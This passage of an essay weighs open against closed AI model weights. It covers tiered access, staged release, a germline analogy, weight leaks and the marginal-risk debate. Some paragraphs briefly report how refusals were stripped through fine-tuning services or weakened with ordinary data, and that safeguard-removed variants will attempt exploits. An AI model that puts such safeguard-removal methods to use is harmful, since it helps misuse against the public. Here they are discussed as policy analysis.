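- Systems for exploration are for researchers and businesses. The weaker ones can have open weights, while access to the stronger ones may require registration, proof of identity and monitoring.
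- Frontier systems have closed weights. Only approved organisations can use them, and the provider keeps records and can withdraw access.

An assessor gives each system a tier from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The system's overall tier is the highest of the four, so a developer cannot move a dangerous system to a lower tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

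Suppose a programming model scores 2 on capability and 1 on the other three scales, so it belongs in tier 2. If the assessors allow its weights to be released, someone can download them and connect the model to software that lets it work for days with authority to act on other systems. Toh and Jain count this kind of autonomy as a reason to move a system towards tier 3. The weights have not changed, but the assessors can no longer restrict them. An open-weight model's tier should therefore depend on the most dangerous system people could readily make from its weights, rather than on the model as released. Toh and Jain partly allow for this by asking whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning.

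Such a system would also require governments to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, but most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary. Toh and Jain acknowledge that weights will leak and that some developers will publish frontier models whatever the rules. They expect tiers to make both rarer and more expensive.

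### Delayed release

A developer can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months while it watched for misuse. Delaying the release of weights gives people time to fix software vulnerabilities that a new model could exploit, or to test the model through an API first.

The benefit lasts only until another developer publishes a similar model. In other words,

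effective delay = the shorter of the planned delay and the wait for a comparable open model

If one developer delays releasing its weights, another may soon release an equally capable open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. If developers in both countries continued at the same pace, the next American open model would match Kimi about three months after Kimi's release. So even if Kimi's developer had planned to wait a year, the public would have had an equally capable open model no more than about three months later than it did. A longer delay would require developers in both countries to wait.

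### Closed weights as a sequestered germline

Keeping the weights on a company's servers comes closest to setting a germline apart. The company may make fine-tuned copies for its customers, but these are like somatic cells, because nobody outside the company can use their weights to make further models. Only the company decides which copy to build its next model from. If a customer's copy proves dangerous, the company can delete it before any other model is made from it.

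Closed weights don't prevent misuse, just as a closed germline doesn't prevent harmful changes in the body. In October 2026, CBS News reported that people had used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. But a company that hosts its model can at least block the accounts responsible.

Closed weights disadvantage people who want to use or study AI. Outside researchers cannot study a model's internal workings or test new safeguards on its weights unless the company gives them special access, and they may be unable to repeat an experiment after the company changes the model. Customers depend on the company's prices and rules and may lose a model they rely on if the company withdraws it. A sea urchin is similarly vulnerable because no other cells can replace the founding cells of its germline if they are lost.

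The disadvantages for society may be larger. If a few companies hold the only copies of the most capable models, they can decide who benefits from them and which questions people may ask. Governments may find a few companies easier to regulate, but they may also come to depend on those companies. Toh and Jain accept that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and their proposal for vetted access would reduce that concentration but not eliminate it.

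### How changes get past the barrier

A closed model can gain public derivatives if a single copy of its weights leaks. In January 2024, someone uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called Miqu to Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral AI confirmed that it was a quantized version of an older Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. Developers rarely build derivatives from quantized models, but the original was unavailable, so people soon converted Miqu back to a higher-precision format and used it in merges.

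People can also alter closed models through the companies' own fine-tuning services. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed GPT-4's refusals this way. The company can delete such a copy, but only if it notices the problem. Checking customers' training data for harmful requests might not be enough, since even the ordinary Alpaca dataset weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A competitor can also distil a closed model into an open one.

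None of these routes is necessary if another developer publishes a comparable model. Closing one company's weights has no effect on another's, just as sequestration protects only the animal that has it. By Raschka's estimate, keeping a model closed would on average prevent outsiders from altering models of its level for only about three months. The delay seems to vary by subject. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is larger than either figure.

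A few months can still be useful if defenders spend them fixing vulnerabilities. But once an open model catches up, anyone can alter it, and it remains available from then on.

### The case for openness

Defenders of open weights see variation as a benefit. Huang writes that open models let people build on advanced abilities "without training every model from scratch" and help organisations match models to jobs. Huang also argues that open weights help spread leadership in AI across companies, institutions and communities. Nvidia would gain from this because more organisations would need its chips, but people with no such interest make the same argument. Toh and Jain, who oppose open frontier models, agree that open weights support independent audits and reduce dependence on a few providers.

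Defenders also argue that an open release adds little to existing risks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this added risk the marginal risk, and proposes assessing it by comparing what people can do with an open model against what they could already do with search engines, ordinary software or closed models, then allowing for society's existing defences. For example, if a model describes a pathogen no better than a library book does, publishing it adds little risk. The paper found that earlier studies of misuse mostly had not made this comparison, so the evidence was insufficient to show how much risk open models added. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government monitor the risks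 and prepare to act.

Both conclusions were about models much weaker than today's. Unlike a book, GLM-5.3 can sometimes write a working exploit for a web browser, and variants with its safeguards removed will try whenever someone asks. A closed model may have the same ability, but a criminal has to get past its refusals and monitoring. The risk the open model adds therefore depends partly on how well those controls work, and closing the weights prevents little harm if they fail often.

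The marginal-risk argument is strong for a single developer when similar weights are already available or soon will be, but it gives governments much less reason to reject a joint limit, provided they can get the developers in every leading country to observe it. Suppose three companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the others to publish. Each can correctly say that its own release would add almost no risk, so all three publish. If they had agreed to wait, none of the models would have become public.
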